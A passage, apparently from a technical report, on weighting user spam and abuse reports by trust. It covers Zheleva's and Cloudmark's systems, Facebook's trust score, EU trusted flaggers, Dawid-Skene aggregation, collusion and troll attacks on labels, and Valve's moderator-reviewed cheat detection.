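The test provides little evidence about mistakes or attacks. Zheleva and colleagues reported choosing the threshold to keep the chance of marking a legitimate campaign as spam below 1%, but the data contained no confirmed legitimate mail to measure false alarms against. The system penalised few users during the test, which they attributed to nobody trying to manipulate it. AOL later owned a patent on the idea, Zheleva's *Systems and methods for reporter-based filtering of electronic communications and messages*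 (2016), though that doesn't mean AOL used it.

### The simulated attackers

To study attacks, Zheleva and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 150 of them malicious, over 1,000 days. Each day 100 users submitted reports, and half of those users were malicious. Honest users correctly reported spam 80% of the time and cast a false "not spam" vote 20% of the time, while the rates for malicious users were 30% and 70%. Users needed a trust score of 0.9 to join the trusted set.

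In each table cell, the first figure is the share of the final trusted set made up of malicious users. The second is the share of all honest users who were in the trusted set.

| Reward *α* | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2%, 99% | 0%, 83% | 0%, 78% |
| 0.3 | 13%, 100% | 5%, 95% | 4%, 93% |
| 0.5 | 14%, 100% | 10%, 97% | 8%, 96% |

Small rewards and heavy penalties kept the attackers out, but also excluded about a fifth of the honest users. These attackers used a poor strategy, however, because they lied in most of their reports while still trying to earn trust. Zheleva and colleagues therefore also varied how often the malicious users reported correctly. When malicious users always reported correctly, they all became trusted, even with *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.9. They made up a little under 20% of the trusted set but only 15% of the accounts, because honest users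 lost trust when they made mistakes.

From these results, Zheleva and colleagues concluded that damage, by which they meant the attackers' share of the trusted set, stays within reasonable limits unless malicious users hold most of the provider's accounts. What an attacker can do with that share depends on his aim.

The system resists a spammer well if he tries to use trusted accounts to get his own spam delivered. It doesn't use "not spam" votes to clear a message, so his accounts can't rescue a campaign, and they lose trust if they try. They can only stay silent, which leaves the system with fewer useful reporters. Because the threshold is a percentage of the trusted set, their silence also makes it harder for honest reporters to reach it. Zheleva and colleagues found that a large enough group of these accounts could make the system useless, although the provider's main filter would keep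 working as before.

Against an attacker who wants to block a competitor's newsletter, the claim fails. He needs only enough trust to pass the 0.2% threshold, and an attacker with 18% of the trusted set has about 90 times that. Zheleva and colleagues' own formula gives the minimum number of accounts as the spam threshold divided by the trust threshold. For the 34,803 trusted users in the recorded data, this is

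69.6 / 0.3 ≈ 232 accounts.

Those users were less than 1% of the provider's accounts, so 232 accounts would be fewer than one in 15,000. The accounts would also need little preparation. One rewarded day brings a new account to 0.3, exactly the trust threshold. A second brings it to 0.51, and 137 accounts at that score would be enough. The simulation looked safer partly because its strictest settings required 22 rewarded days before an account joined the trusted set.

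The attacker has to earn those rewards. Each spam message rewards only the first account to report it, so his 137 accounts must be first a total of 274 times, but he can send the spam himself. He also risks nothing by reporting the newsletter, because the rules never penalise a false spam report. Zheleva and colleagues acknowledged that the trust of a user who reports everything as spam may never fall. They argued that a spammer gains nothing by this, which is true if the spammer only wants his own mail delivered.

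Once the system wrongly marks the newsletter as spam, it lowers the trust of subscribers who object. A subscriber with a trust of 0.8 who votes "not spam" on three issues ends up at 0.1. Zheleva and colleagues recognised this danger for newsletters and other bulk mail. They suggested penalising only votes cast within a limited time after the system marks a campaign, and letting operators lower the trust of people who report mail the operators consider legitimate. The second remedy adds a reviewed outcome, and is the only part of the design that could correct a trusted majority when it is wrong.

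### What Cloudmark published

*Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (Prakash and O'Donnell, 2005) describes a similar system that Cloudmark, an anti-spam company, ran commercially. A user's software turns a reported message into a short fingerprint, and the service blocks matching mail for everyone only after several trusted members report the same fingerprint. A component called the Trust Evaluation System determines which members are trusted.

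Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* gives more of the rules. The company began with a few hand-picked reporters. Everyone else starts at zero and earns a small reward for being among the first to report a message that highly trusted members confirm. Penalties for disagreeing with the trusted majority are larger than the rewards. Cloudmark says the service filtered spam for some 180 million people, so this design ran for a long time on a live platform, unlike Zheleva and colleagues' system.

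In Cloudmark's system, "not spam" votes count against a fingerprint in proportion to each voter's trust, and enough of them remove it from the blocking list within seconds. This lets the service correct its mistakes quickly, but it also gives spammers a way to attack the system. According to Cloudmark, attackers most commonly try to unblock their mailings before sending them to the general population.

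In the 40-against-60 example, 60 new accounts would have no effect, because each would have zero trust. Soon after launch, Cloudmark noticed that some newsletters kept switching between blocked and allowed because trusted members disagreed about them. It changed the system to mark such messages as *contested* and leave the decision to other filters. A spammer with enough trusted accounts might use this rule to get his mail marked as contested without winning the vote. Cloudmark doesn't discuss this possibility, but it seems to follow from the design.

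Cloudmark argues that attackers have to behave like good recipients for a long time to get even one trusted identity, and that one or a few such identities do negligible damage. That's plausible, but the company gives no figures for larger groups, the number of attacks or the rate of false alarms. It also says that the live system uses a variation of the published formula to make it less vulnerable, but doesn't explain how it differs. Its account is good evidence that a trust system can work at scale, but weak evidence about how many bad accounts it can withstand.

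### Trust earned in order to be abused

All these systems let an attacker build up trust by reporting real spam correctly, then use that trust to give false reports more weight. The platform benefits from the correct reports in the meantime. Building a good record takes time, but the attacker can avoid the wait by buying accounts that already have one, at a higher price, or by hijacking them.

How much an attacker can do with the trust his accounts have earned depends on the penalty for false reports and on who decides which reports were false. Suppose 60 attacking accounts and 40 honest reporters all have the same record, 9 right out of 10, and the platform uses the Beta estimate with *a* = *b* = 1, which gives each of them a score of 0.83. The attackers win the first weighted vote by 50 to 33. If the platform treats the winning side as correct, it raises the attackers' scores to 0.85 and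 lowers the honest reporters' to 0.77. The attackers win the next vote by 51 to 31, and their lead grows.

A reviewer who checks each campaign afterwards can reverse this, but slowly. After one corrected campaign, the attackers still win the next by 46 to 34. They win five campaigns before tying the sixth. The Beta estimate counts their five lies as ordinary mistakes, and an honest reporter could also make five mistakes.

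If each false vote halved an account's trust, the attackers' trust would drop from 0.83 to 0.42 after the first corrected campaign, and they would lose the second by at least 33 to 25. A heavy penalty therefore limits each group of accounts to about one success, which may be enough for an attacker who cares about only one campaign. The penalty is also hard on honest people, who sometimes click the wrong button or vote on a newsletter that others consider spam.

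The platform can make the first success harder by capping how much an account's trust counts in any one decision. If no account could count for more than 0.6, the 60 attackers would still beat the 40 honest reporters by 36 to 24, so the cap wouldn't help when attackers outnumber honest reporters. It would stop a handful of very old accounts from deciding a vote alone. Such measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out, and whether any scoring rule can firmly limit the damage is a mathematical question.

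### Facebook's secret score

In August 2018, The Washington Post's *Facebook rating trustworthiness of users* reported that Facebook had begun to score its users from zero to one. The company had developed the score over the previous year as part of its work against false news. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, said some users were reporting true stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt a particular publisher.

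In an example quoted by Boing Boing, Lyons said that if a user reported an article as false and a fact-checker confirmed it, Facebook might give that user's later reports more weight than those of someone who reported many articles indiscriminately, including true ones. Facebook based this score on past reports, treating fact-checkers' decisions as the correct answers. It used the score with many other signals to help decide which stories should be reviewed.

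A Facebook spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking*, that the idea of a centralised reputation score was "just plain wrong". The company said it had developed a process to protect against people who reported news indiscriminately and tried to game the system. Facebook's account is compatible with the *Post*'s, because Lyons had also told the paper that no single unified score existed and that the score it described was not an absolute measure of anyone's credibility.

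Facebook withheld almost everything needed to judge the score. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) noted that Lyons gave no details of the criteria. The only one she acknowledged was a person's history of reports, according to The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018). Public accounts disagreed about whether a higher score meant more trust. TheWrap's *Facebook Denies Ranking Its Users to Fight Fake News* described a number that rose as a user made more false reports. Facebook published no error rate and no comparison of its decisions with and without the score. These accounts all date from August 2018 and show that Facebook had a live scoring system then, but not how well it worked or how long it lasted.

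Using the score to choose what fact-checkers see can also make it harder for new users to build a record. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of reported stories. If Facebook sent them mainly stories that high-scoring users had reported, they would seldom check a newcomer's reports. A platform can avoid this by sending fact-checkers a random sample of reports from new accounts.

Facebook kept its criteria secret so that people couldn't game them. Zheleva and colleagues also relied partly on secrecy, noting that a malicious user can't check the system's settings directly. But he may be able to estimate them. With a few hundred mailboxes, he could send a test mailing, report it from 50 accounts, and see whether the next copies arrive in the spam folder. If they don't, he can try again with 100. Changing the settings often would make such tests less useful.

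Secrecy also affects people who have done nothing wrong. TechRadar's *Facebook is using a reliability score to stamp out trolls* reported that users could not check their own score. A user whose reports stopped counting because of a fact-checker's error or a hijacked account would therefore not find out and could not appeal. *Columbia Journalism Review*, in *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it's top secret* (2018), asked whether the score would affect the ranking of a user's own posts, or whether Facebook would share it with banks or the government. A platform can reduce these worries without publishing its formula if it uses the score only to weight reports and tells users when it stops counting theirs.

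### Trust that a regulator appoints

European law takes a more open approach to reports of illegal content. Under Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can appoint an organisation as a *trusted flagger* if the organisation shows expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, independence from online platforms, and care and accuracy in its reports. Platforms must give priority to its reports in that area. The organisation must publish an account of these reports at least once a year.

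An attacker can't get this status by opening accounts or earn it by reporting other people's spam, because a regulator examines each applicant. But appointed organisations see only a small part of what users see, and they can't tell whether a particular person wanted a particular newsletter. A platform also still has to check their notices, because Article 22 gives the notices priority but doesn't require the platform to agree with them. An operator that trains on these notices should therefore store them as reports from a highly trusted source, separate from reviewed outcomes.

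Appointed trust takes longer to lose than earned trust. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform passes the evidence to the regulator. If the regulator opens an investigation, it suspends the organisation's trusted status, and it must let the organisation respond before revoking that status. An email provider using Zheleva and colleagues' rules could halve an account's trust as soon as it processes one vote. The slower procedure makes sense for a few known organisations, but a platform could not follow it for millions of accounts.

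Article 23 also covers ordinary reporters. If a person or organisation frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It has to consider how many unfounded notices they sent, what share of their total this was, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended. Thirty unfounded notices out of 40 suggest abuse, whereas 30 out of 3,000 may be honest mistakes. A trust score uses some of the same facts. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples, so reporters can learn what leads to a suspension, whereas Facebook offered no comparable explanation of its score.

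The rule works better against one persistent abuser than against a large group. The platform can warn and then suspend an account that sends 60 unfounded notices, but if 60 accounts send one each, none of them has done so frequently, so the rule doesn't apply. An attacker who receives a warning also learns that the platform has noticed the account, and can switch to another. Article 23 is about processing notices and doesn't mention training data, so suspending a reporter doesn't by itself remove the labels they have already supplied.

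## How are labels weighted when nobody knows the right answer?

A platform can score reporters against planted items or fact-checkers' decisions, but most user labels never get such a check. It can still combine the labels that several reporters gave the same item. The simplest way is a majority vote, which works well when reporters make their mistakes independently. If each reporter is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 65% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But a majority vote gives every reporter the same weight, however accurate they are.

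### The best weight when accuracy is known

Suppose a message is equally likely to be spam or good mail before anyone votes. A reporter who is right with probability *p* then calls it spam. The reporter would do so with probability *p* if the message were spam and 1 − *p* if it were good, so the vote multiplies the odds of spam by *p* / (1 − *p*). If the reporters err independently, the platform can multiply the factors from all their votes. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

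*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions.

| Accuracy *p* | Effect of one vote on the odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | × 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | 2.20 |
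| 0.99 | × 99 | 4.60 |

A reporter who is right 90% of the time outvotes five reporters who are each right 60% of the time, but not six. Someone who guesses at random gets zero weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that a negative weight reverses that person's vote, and warns that such weights can cause problems in practice.

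Log-odds weights penalize poor records more than the trust scores in the previous section, which gave a 90% reporter only one and a half times the weight of a 60% reporter. In the example with 60 attacking accounts and 40 experienced honest reporters, the attackers needed only one correct report per account to win under the lenient setting. With log-odds weights they would need two, so the improvement is small.

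Berend and Kontorovich also proved that the chance of a wrong result falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (*p* − ½) × *w* over all reporters grows. A 90% reporter adds 0.88 to this sum and a 60% reporter adds 0.04, so one good reporter contributes as much as about 22 mediocre ones. This gap is wider than the gap between their vote weights because mediocre reporters often vote on opposite sides and cancel out.

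The platform has to estimate *p*, and an account that was right on its only checked report would get an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analysed a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus ½, which stays finite but can't take full advantage of a single excellent reporter.

The formula also assumes that reporters make errors independently, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption. If 60 independent reporters with 60% accuracy all call a message good, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of about 37 billion. If one person with 60% accuracy controls all 60 accounts, the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.5.

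### Dawid and Skene's method

To find the reliable reporters, an operator needs to know the right labels, and to find the right labels it needs to know the reliable reporters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with this problem in medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true answer may not be available. Applied to spam reports, their method works like this:

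1. Guess the label of every message, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each reporter calls spam good and how often each calls good mail spam.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each message is spam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Let *a* be the chance that a reporter labels a spam message "spam", and *b* the chance that they label a good message "spam". Their spam report multiplies the odds of spam by *a* / *b*, and their "not spam" vote multiplies them by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*). Someone who reports everything has *a* = *b* = 1, so their reports have no effect. Zheleva and colleagues' system, by contrast, might never lower such a user's trust.

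Dawid and Skene's method does well when reporters err independently. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) simulated 13 independent sources with accuracies between 30% and 92%. The method got 99.2% of 160 questions right, compared with 97.8% for majority vote.

### Seven reporters, four of them colluding

Now suppose three honest reporters (A, B and C) and four colluding reporters (D to G) all label the same eight messages. Each honest reporter makes one mistake. The colluders label the first six messages correctly but mark the last two, which are their own spam, as good.

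| Message | True label | A | B | C | D, E, F and G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | good | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 2 | spam | spam | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 3 | spam | spam | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 4 | good | good | spam | good | good | good |
| 5 | good | good | good | spam | good | good |
| 6 | good | good | good | good | good | good |
| 7 | spam | spam | spam | spam | good | good |
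| 8 | spam | spam | spam | spam | good | good |

The majority is wrong about messages 7 and 8, by four votes to three. The method next compares each reporter's labels with the majority's. To keep the arithmetic short, the figures below use a single accuracy for each reporter. Each reporter's count also includes one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, as in the Beta estimate.

| | Each honest reporter | Each colluder |
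|---|---|---|
| True record | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Record against the majority | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Record against the majority on messages 7 and 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 0.41 | 2.20 |

The colluders appear to be the best reporters, with a perfect record on the messages they attacked. In the next round, they win messages 7 and 8 by 8.8 to 1.2 instead of 4 to 3. No label changes, so the method stops. The version with two error rates per reporter gives the same labels.

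Starting from the true labels would help only briefly. Each honest reporter would have a weight of 1.39 and each colluder 0.85, so the honest reporters would outweigh the colluders on messages 7 and 8 by 4.2 to 3.4. That small lead would make each message only 68% likely to be spam. Because the method uses these probabilities to re-estimate accuracy, it would treat the colluders' labels as partly correct, and the probability would fall to 17%.

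The assumption that reporters err independently fails here because the colluders are following one plan. Four independent reporters would rarely agree on all eight messages unless they were all very accurate, so the colluders' agreement counts as evidence of their accuracy.

### Shared errors in recent tests

A group can produce the same failure without anyone planning it. Berti-Equille had 13 AI systems answer 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Six of the systems were variants of one weak language model and often made the same mistakes. Majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method 50%. The method also ranked the weak group first and gave that group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions. This confirms that the method can do worse than majority vote on real data, but the recorded answers came from AI systems, so they don't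 show how often human reporters make the same mistakes as each other.

Berti-Equille's remedy divides each vote by the size of the voter's group, so six copies of one model count as about one vote. The operator can form groups from provenance or from how often sources agree. Either kind of grouping raised accuracy on the MMLU questions to about 71% without any correct answers to learn from.

Berti-Equille also tested the remedy against invented sources that all gave the same wrong answer. Majority vote collapsed once the invented sources outnumbered the rest. Grouping by provenance kept accuracy at about 86% however many invented sources there were, provided the records showed their common origin. When that origin was hidden, grouping by agreement still gave about 72%. Grouping by shared mistakes gave only about 46%, because it identified mistakes using the current best guess, which the false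 majority had already determined.

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Sybils against four *truth-discovery* methods, which database researchers developed to settle conflicts between sources. Like Dawid and Skene's method, these estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together. The tests added simulated Sybils to recorded data, all giving the same false answer to a question. One dataset came from bookshops that listed different authors for the same books. Typically, four honest shops gave the right answer in its most common form. With five Sybils per book, the precision of one method fell from 53% to 12%, and with ten it fell to 1%.

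The other dataset contained about 20 labels from paid workers on each of 1,000 items. When 20 Sybils attacked each item, three of the four methods got every item wrong. Maguluri and colleagues concluded that such methods fail once an item has about as many Sybils as honest sources that agree on the right answer. A plain majority vote fails at about the same point, so the extra calculation gave little protection against this attack.

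Their own system ranks sources by evidence from before the attack, such as a worker's results on a separate qualification test. An answer from a top-ranked source overrides any number of answers from newcomers. They prove that this holds against unlimited Sybils, but they assume that an attacker can't obtain a top-ranked account. On a consumer platform, an attacker may be able to buy or hijack one.

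Other recent work either models dependence between reporters or assumes there is none. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated many reports based on one piece of evidence, and found that aggregation deteriorated quickly when it treated them as independent. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) builds on Dawid and Skene's method and keeps its assumption that annotators label independently, so its model doesn't allow for collusion. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) includes adversarial annotators in its theory, but defines them as annotators whose accuracy is below one half. That definition excludes the colluders in the seven-reporter example, who label 75% of the messages correctly.

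### Penalties for disagreement

In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2014) studied crowdsourced labels, which companies buy from large numbers of online workers. They aimed to remove adversaries before aggregating the labels, without assuming that adversaries follow any particular strategy. Their two scoring rules use only the items on which workers disagree.

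The first rule, the *soft penalty*, splits one penalty point among the workers who gave an item the same label. If one worker says "good" and six say "spam", the first gets a penalty of 1 and the other six get 1/6 each. A worker's score is the average penalty over disputed items. In the seven-reporter example, each honest reporter scores 0.4 and each colluder 0.2, so this rule would remove an honest reporter first.

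The second rule, the *hard penalty*, gives a whole point to just one worker on each side of a dispute. It spreads the points as evenly as possible by minimizing the sum of *d*(*d* + 1)/2 over all workers, where *d* is the number of points a worker has. Accounts that take part in many disputes still tend to collect more points. With only five disputes among the seven reporters, three reporters end up with two points each, and at least two of those three are honest.

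Jagabathula and colleagues proved that the soft penalty ranks workers by their true reliability with high probability as the number of labels per item grows. They proved this for the simplest case, in which there are no adversaries, all workers label the same number of items and all items get the same number of labels.

They also considered adversaries who give every item the same label. If half the items are spam, a worker who never makes mistakes gets a lower soft penalty than these adversaries only when the honest share of workers is above

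1 / (1 + *μ*),

where *μ* is twice the average accuracy of honest workers, minus 1. If honest workers are right 90% of the time on average, more than 56% of the workers must be honest. If they are right 60% of the time, the figure rises to 83%.

A stronger attacker knows every honest label and coordinates all his accounts. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that such an attacker limits the accuracy of every aggregation method that treats accounts and items as interchangeable. Suppose only 40 honest reporters labelled a set of 1,000 messages. With 40 accounts, an attacker can copy the pattern of who labelled which message and give the opposite label each time. The two groups then look exactly alike, so any such method gets at least 500 of the messages wrong in the worst case. This is true even if honest reporters never make mistakes.

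This limit applies to methods that use only the labels. A platform can avoid it by also using other information, such as account age, earlier records or reviewed outcomes.

Jagabathula and colleagues also bounded the damage when the hard penalty decides the labels. If each honest worker has about ten points before the attack, 40 adversaries can spoil at least 390 items but no more than 800. This limits the total damage, but it does little to protect the victims of a spammer who cares about only one campaign.

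The tests on recorded data used five collections of labels, mostly from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Removing up to ten workers with the highest hard penalties raised average accuracy from 80.0% to 82.5% for majority vote and from 81.6% to 84.7% for Dawid and Skene's method. On one collection of judgements about search results, Dawid and Skene's method improved from 64.7% to 78.9%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Jagabathula and colleagues reported the best accuracy they got from removing up to ten workers. An operator without the right answers could not tell how many to remove for the best accuracy. The workers it caught included some who always gave the same label, some who were mostly wrong and some who answered at random. The results don't show how well it would catch a coordinated group.

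In simulations with 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, removing workers sometimes increased errors. When the most active workers lied about everything, removing the 15 workers with the highest penalties increased the errors of Dawid and Skene's method by 49%, because the method had been reversing the liars' labels and learning from them.

### Helpers and trolls

A platform can also judge a label by the item's content. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied this at Meta with classifiers that separate safe chat messages from unsafe ones. Paid workers had written and labelled the messages. Ju and colleagues divided 200 of them among simulated users, with about ten each, and replaced some of the labels with false ones. In most experiments half the users were *helpers*, who labelled correctly, and half were one of these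 kinds of *troll*:

- ordinary trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels;
- master trolls, who did the same but supplied messages that were hard to classify;
- safe trolls, who called everything safe;
- unsafe trolls, who called everything unsafe;
- lazy trolls, who often labelled at random;
- gaslight trolls, who supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and called them all safe.

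Most of the defences used cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. One defence removed every label that differed from the model's prediction, and another removed all the labels of users who disagreed with the model too often. A third combined the two by removing the users who disagreed most often and then individual labels from the rest. The soft version scored each label partly on how well it matched the model's prediction and partly on how well the same user's other labels did.

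The table gives the error rate of the final classifier on messages with correct labels.

| Defence | Helpers only | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove labels | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
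| Soft user score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The combined defence did best against most kinds of troll. Removing whole users was less effective because it also discarded the 20% of messages that ordinary trolls labelled correctly, and the classifier had very little data. Against gaslight trolls, every defence in the table did worse than no defence. Ju and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind, so the model could not learn that these labels were wrong.

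Of these, gaslight trolls are the most like a spammer with a new kind of message. If the spammer's accounts are nearly the only ones to label such messages, a model trained on the rest of the data may not recognise them as spam either.

Half the users were trolls, but ordinary trolls made only about 40% of the labels false, so the cross-validated models could still learn mostly correct labels. The trolls shared a habit of lying but didn't choose targets together, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if 60 accounts labelled honestly most of the time and lied about one campaign.

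Ju and colleagues ran a smaller test on 527 messages from the live use of BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. A soft user score was better at detecting troll-like messages than a score for each message alone. This is evidence from real users that bad behaviour tends to come from the same people. But these users hadn't labelled anything, and the test didn't include retraining a model on the filtered data.

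### Reversing a liar's labels

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, argued against removing trolls who lie consistently. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time tells a platform as much as someone who is right 90% of the time, if the platform knows to reverse their labels. Ilagan also warned that trolls could overwhelm cross-validation if enough of them coordinated their labels.

Ilagan's alternative sends each message to several users and fits a statistical model much like Dawid and Skene's. The model sorts the messages into two groups but doesn't show which group is safe, because it would fit the votes equally well with the group names swapped. Ilagan therefore assumed that the larger group was safe. This lets the method recover the right labels even when most users are lying.

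Ilagan tested the method with simulated users. Each of 200 messages went to five users chosen at random from 50, and either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. When 90% were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the inferred labels were highly accurate and always better than majority vote. When 90% were trolls who mostly labelled at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority vote. Ilagan did not compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' defences.

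The result depends on trolls lying about almost everything. If an account labels ordinary mail correctly and lies only about its owner's campaign, reversing its labels would make most of them wrong. Ilagan acknowledged that the assumption about the larger group can also fail when a platform retrains on small batches.

An attacker could also exploit reversal by having his accounts lie about other people's mail until the platform starts reversing their votes. The accounts could then truthfully report his spam, and the platform would count each report as a vote that the spam was good.

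### Lying only where it matters

An attacker can keep his accounts' weight high by labelling most items correctly. In the seven-reporter example, weighting reporters by their true accuracy would have given the honest ones more total weight, because the colluders lied about a quarter of the messages. If the colluders had lied about only 2%, they would have had more total weight even with everyone's true accuracy known.

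Suppose honest reporters are right 90% of the time, while the attacker's accounts label 98 of every 100 messages correctly and lie about the other two. The log-odds formula then gives each attacking account a weight of 3.9 and each honest reporter 2.2. On the two messages that matter to the attacker, 23 of his accounts would outvote 40 honest reporters. The formula uses average accuracy, which doesn't measure how likely an account is to lie about a particular message.

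*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) treats poisoning as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses labels by anticipating how the platform will respond. Such attacks substantially increased the errors of truth-discovery methods on one synthetic and two recorded datasets, and against one method, 10% of workers were enough to do this. The paper also proposes two defences, which substantially reduced the errors. One keeps all the workers but limits their effect with a median, and the other uses workers' influence on the result to identify and remove suspects.

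Estimating each account's accuracy separately for each kind of message would force the attacker to build a record on mail similar to his own. But if his accounts already outnumber honest reporters on that kind of mail, a separate estimate makes them look even more accurate, as it did for messages 7 and 8.

### Honest minorities

A serious objection to all these methods is that they can give people's labels less weight because they were right when most others were wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 posts contain insults that only members of one community recognise. Two of the seven reporters belong to that community and label all ten posts correctly, while the other five label them harmless. On the other 90 posts, each reporter is right 90% of the time and the majority is always right.

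The two community members have a true accuracy of 91%, and the other five have 81%. Dawid and Skene's method, starting from majority vote, would swap these figures, giving the five 91% and the two 81%. The five would then win on the ten insults by 11.6 to 2.9, compared with 5 to 2 in the unweighted vote. A model trained on the result would learn that the insults were acceptable, and the platform would record low scores for the two people who understood them.

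Filtering out users can discard honest labels, which raised the error rate from 4% to 6% in Ju and colleagues' tests with only helpers. When ordinary trolls were present, the combined defence found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. A small loss of accuracy can hide greater unfairness if most of the discarded honest labels come from one group, but Ju and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

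The recent paper *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* studies whether aggregation gives different demographic groups positive labels at different rates. A method could give every group positive labels at the same rate and still ignore reporters who belong to a minority.

Discounting groups that vote alike can also give minorities too little weight. If hundreds of real people from one community report the same abuse, grouping by agreement could count them as about one vote. Berti-Equille measured the equivalent loss with AI systems by adding ten slightly altered copies of the strongest one. Majority vote improved from 61% to 81% because the copies were usually right, but the version that grouped systems by provenance stayed at 71% to 72%.

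Operators can limit the harm by using low weights only to combine labels, never to justify punishing a reporter. They can also avoid treating every disagreement as an error. X's Community Notes does this by estimating the viewpoints of the people who rate its notes. A platform that takes neither precaution may silence the people best able to recognise a particular kind of abuse.

Votes alone may not show whether a dissenting group is honest. Berti-Equille looked for a statistic that would predict, without knowing the correct answers, whether discounting the largest group would help or hurt. Neither of the two candidates worked reliably across 2,852 combinations of AI systems. But using just 20 checked questions to pick the single best system gave 80.5% accuracy on the MMLU sample, compared with 71.1% for grouping by provenance without checked answers.

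## What do moderator-reviewed labels add, and how are they kept apart from user reports?

When users disagree, a few checked answers can often show which side is honest, even though the votes alone may not. Moderators, fact-checkers and appointed volunteers produce such answers every day. An attacker with 60 accounts can outvote 40 honest reporters, but those accounts have no vote in a moderator's decision. Review is expensive, so a large service can check only a small part of what its users post.

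A platform can keep moderator decisions and user reports apart by storing them in separate fields, so that a decision never overwrites the reports on an item and reports are never treated as a decision, however many there are. An item that nobody has reviewed should have an empty decision field, not the label "acceptable". The platform should also record whether an item came up for review because a user reported it, a model flagged it, its owner appealed, or it was part of a random sample. It should date each decision, because reviewers change their minds. *Listen to What They Say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2023), a study of reports on Facebook and Instagram, noted significant changes in fact-checkers' ratings as late as nine months after data collection.

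A platform can use user reports and moderator-reviewed labels in three ways. In a *triage* design, it uses reports only to choose which items reviewers see, and trains the model only on the reviewers' decisions. In a *mixed-label* design, it trains the model on both kinds of label, with different weights. In a *prediction* design, it feeds reports into a model that predicts what a reviewer would decide.

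### Triage at Valve

Valve used triage to catch cheats in its shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. When players reported someone, volunteers from the player community watched a replay of the match and decided whether to convict. In 2018, PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* described how Valve had trained a detector, VACnet, on these verdicts. VACnet examines 140 of a player's shots from eight rounds, including how the player's aim moved just before and after each shot, the weapon, the distance and the result. It then estimates how likely the volunteers would be to convict.

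VACnet also submitted cases to the same volunteers, who convicted in 80% to 95% of them, but in only 15% to 30% of the cases that came from players. If Valve had trained on the player reports directly, at least 70% of its "cheating" labels would have contradicted the volunteers' verdicts.

Valve still sent players' reports to the volunteers, who could recognise new kinds of cheating that VACnet had not yet learned. In the abstract of his conference talk, Valve programmer McDonald (2018) claimed that regular retraining let the system pick up new cheating behaviour within hours, and that certain types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. These are Valve's own figures from a live platform. The conviction rate measures only how often the volunteers agreed with VACnet, so it doesn't show how often they were right.

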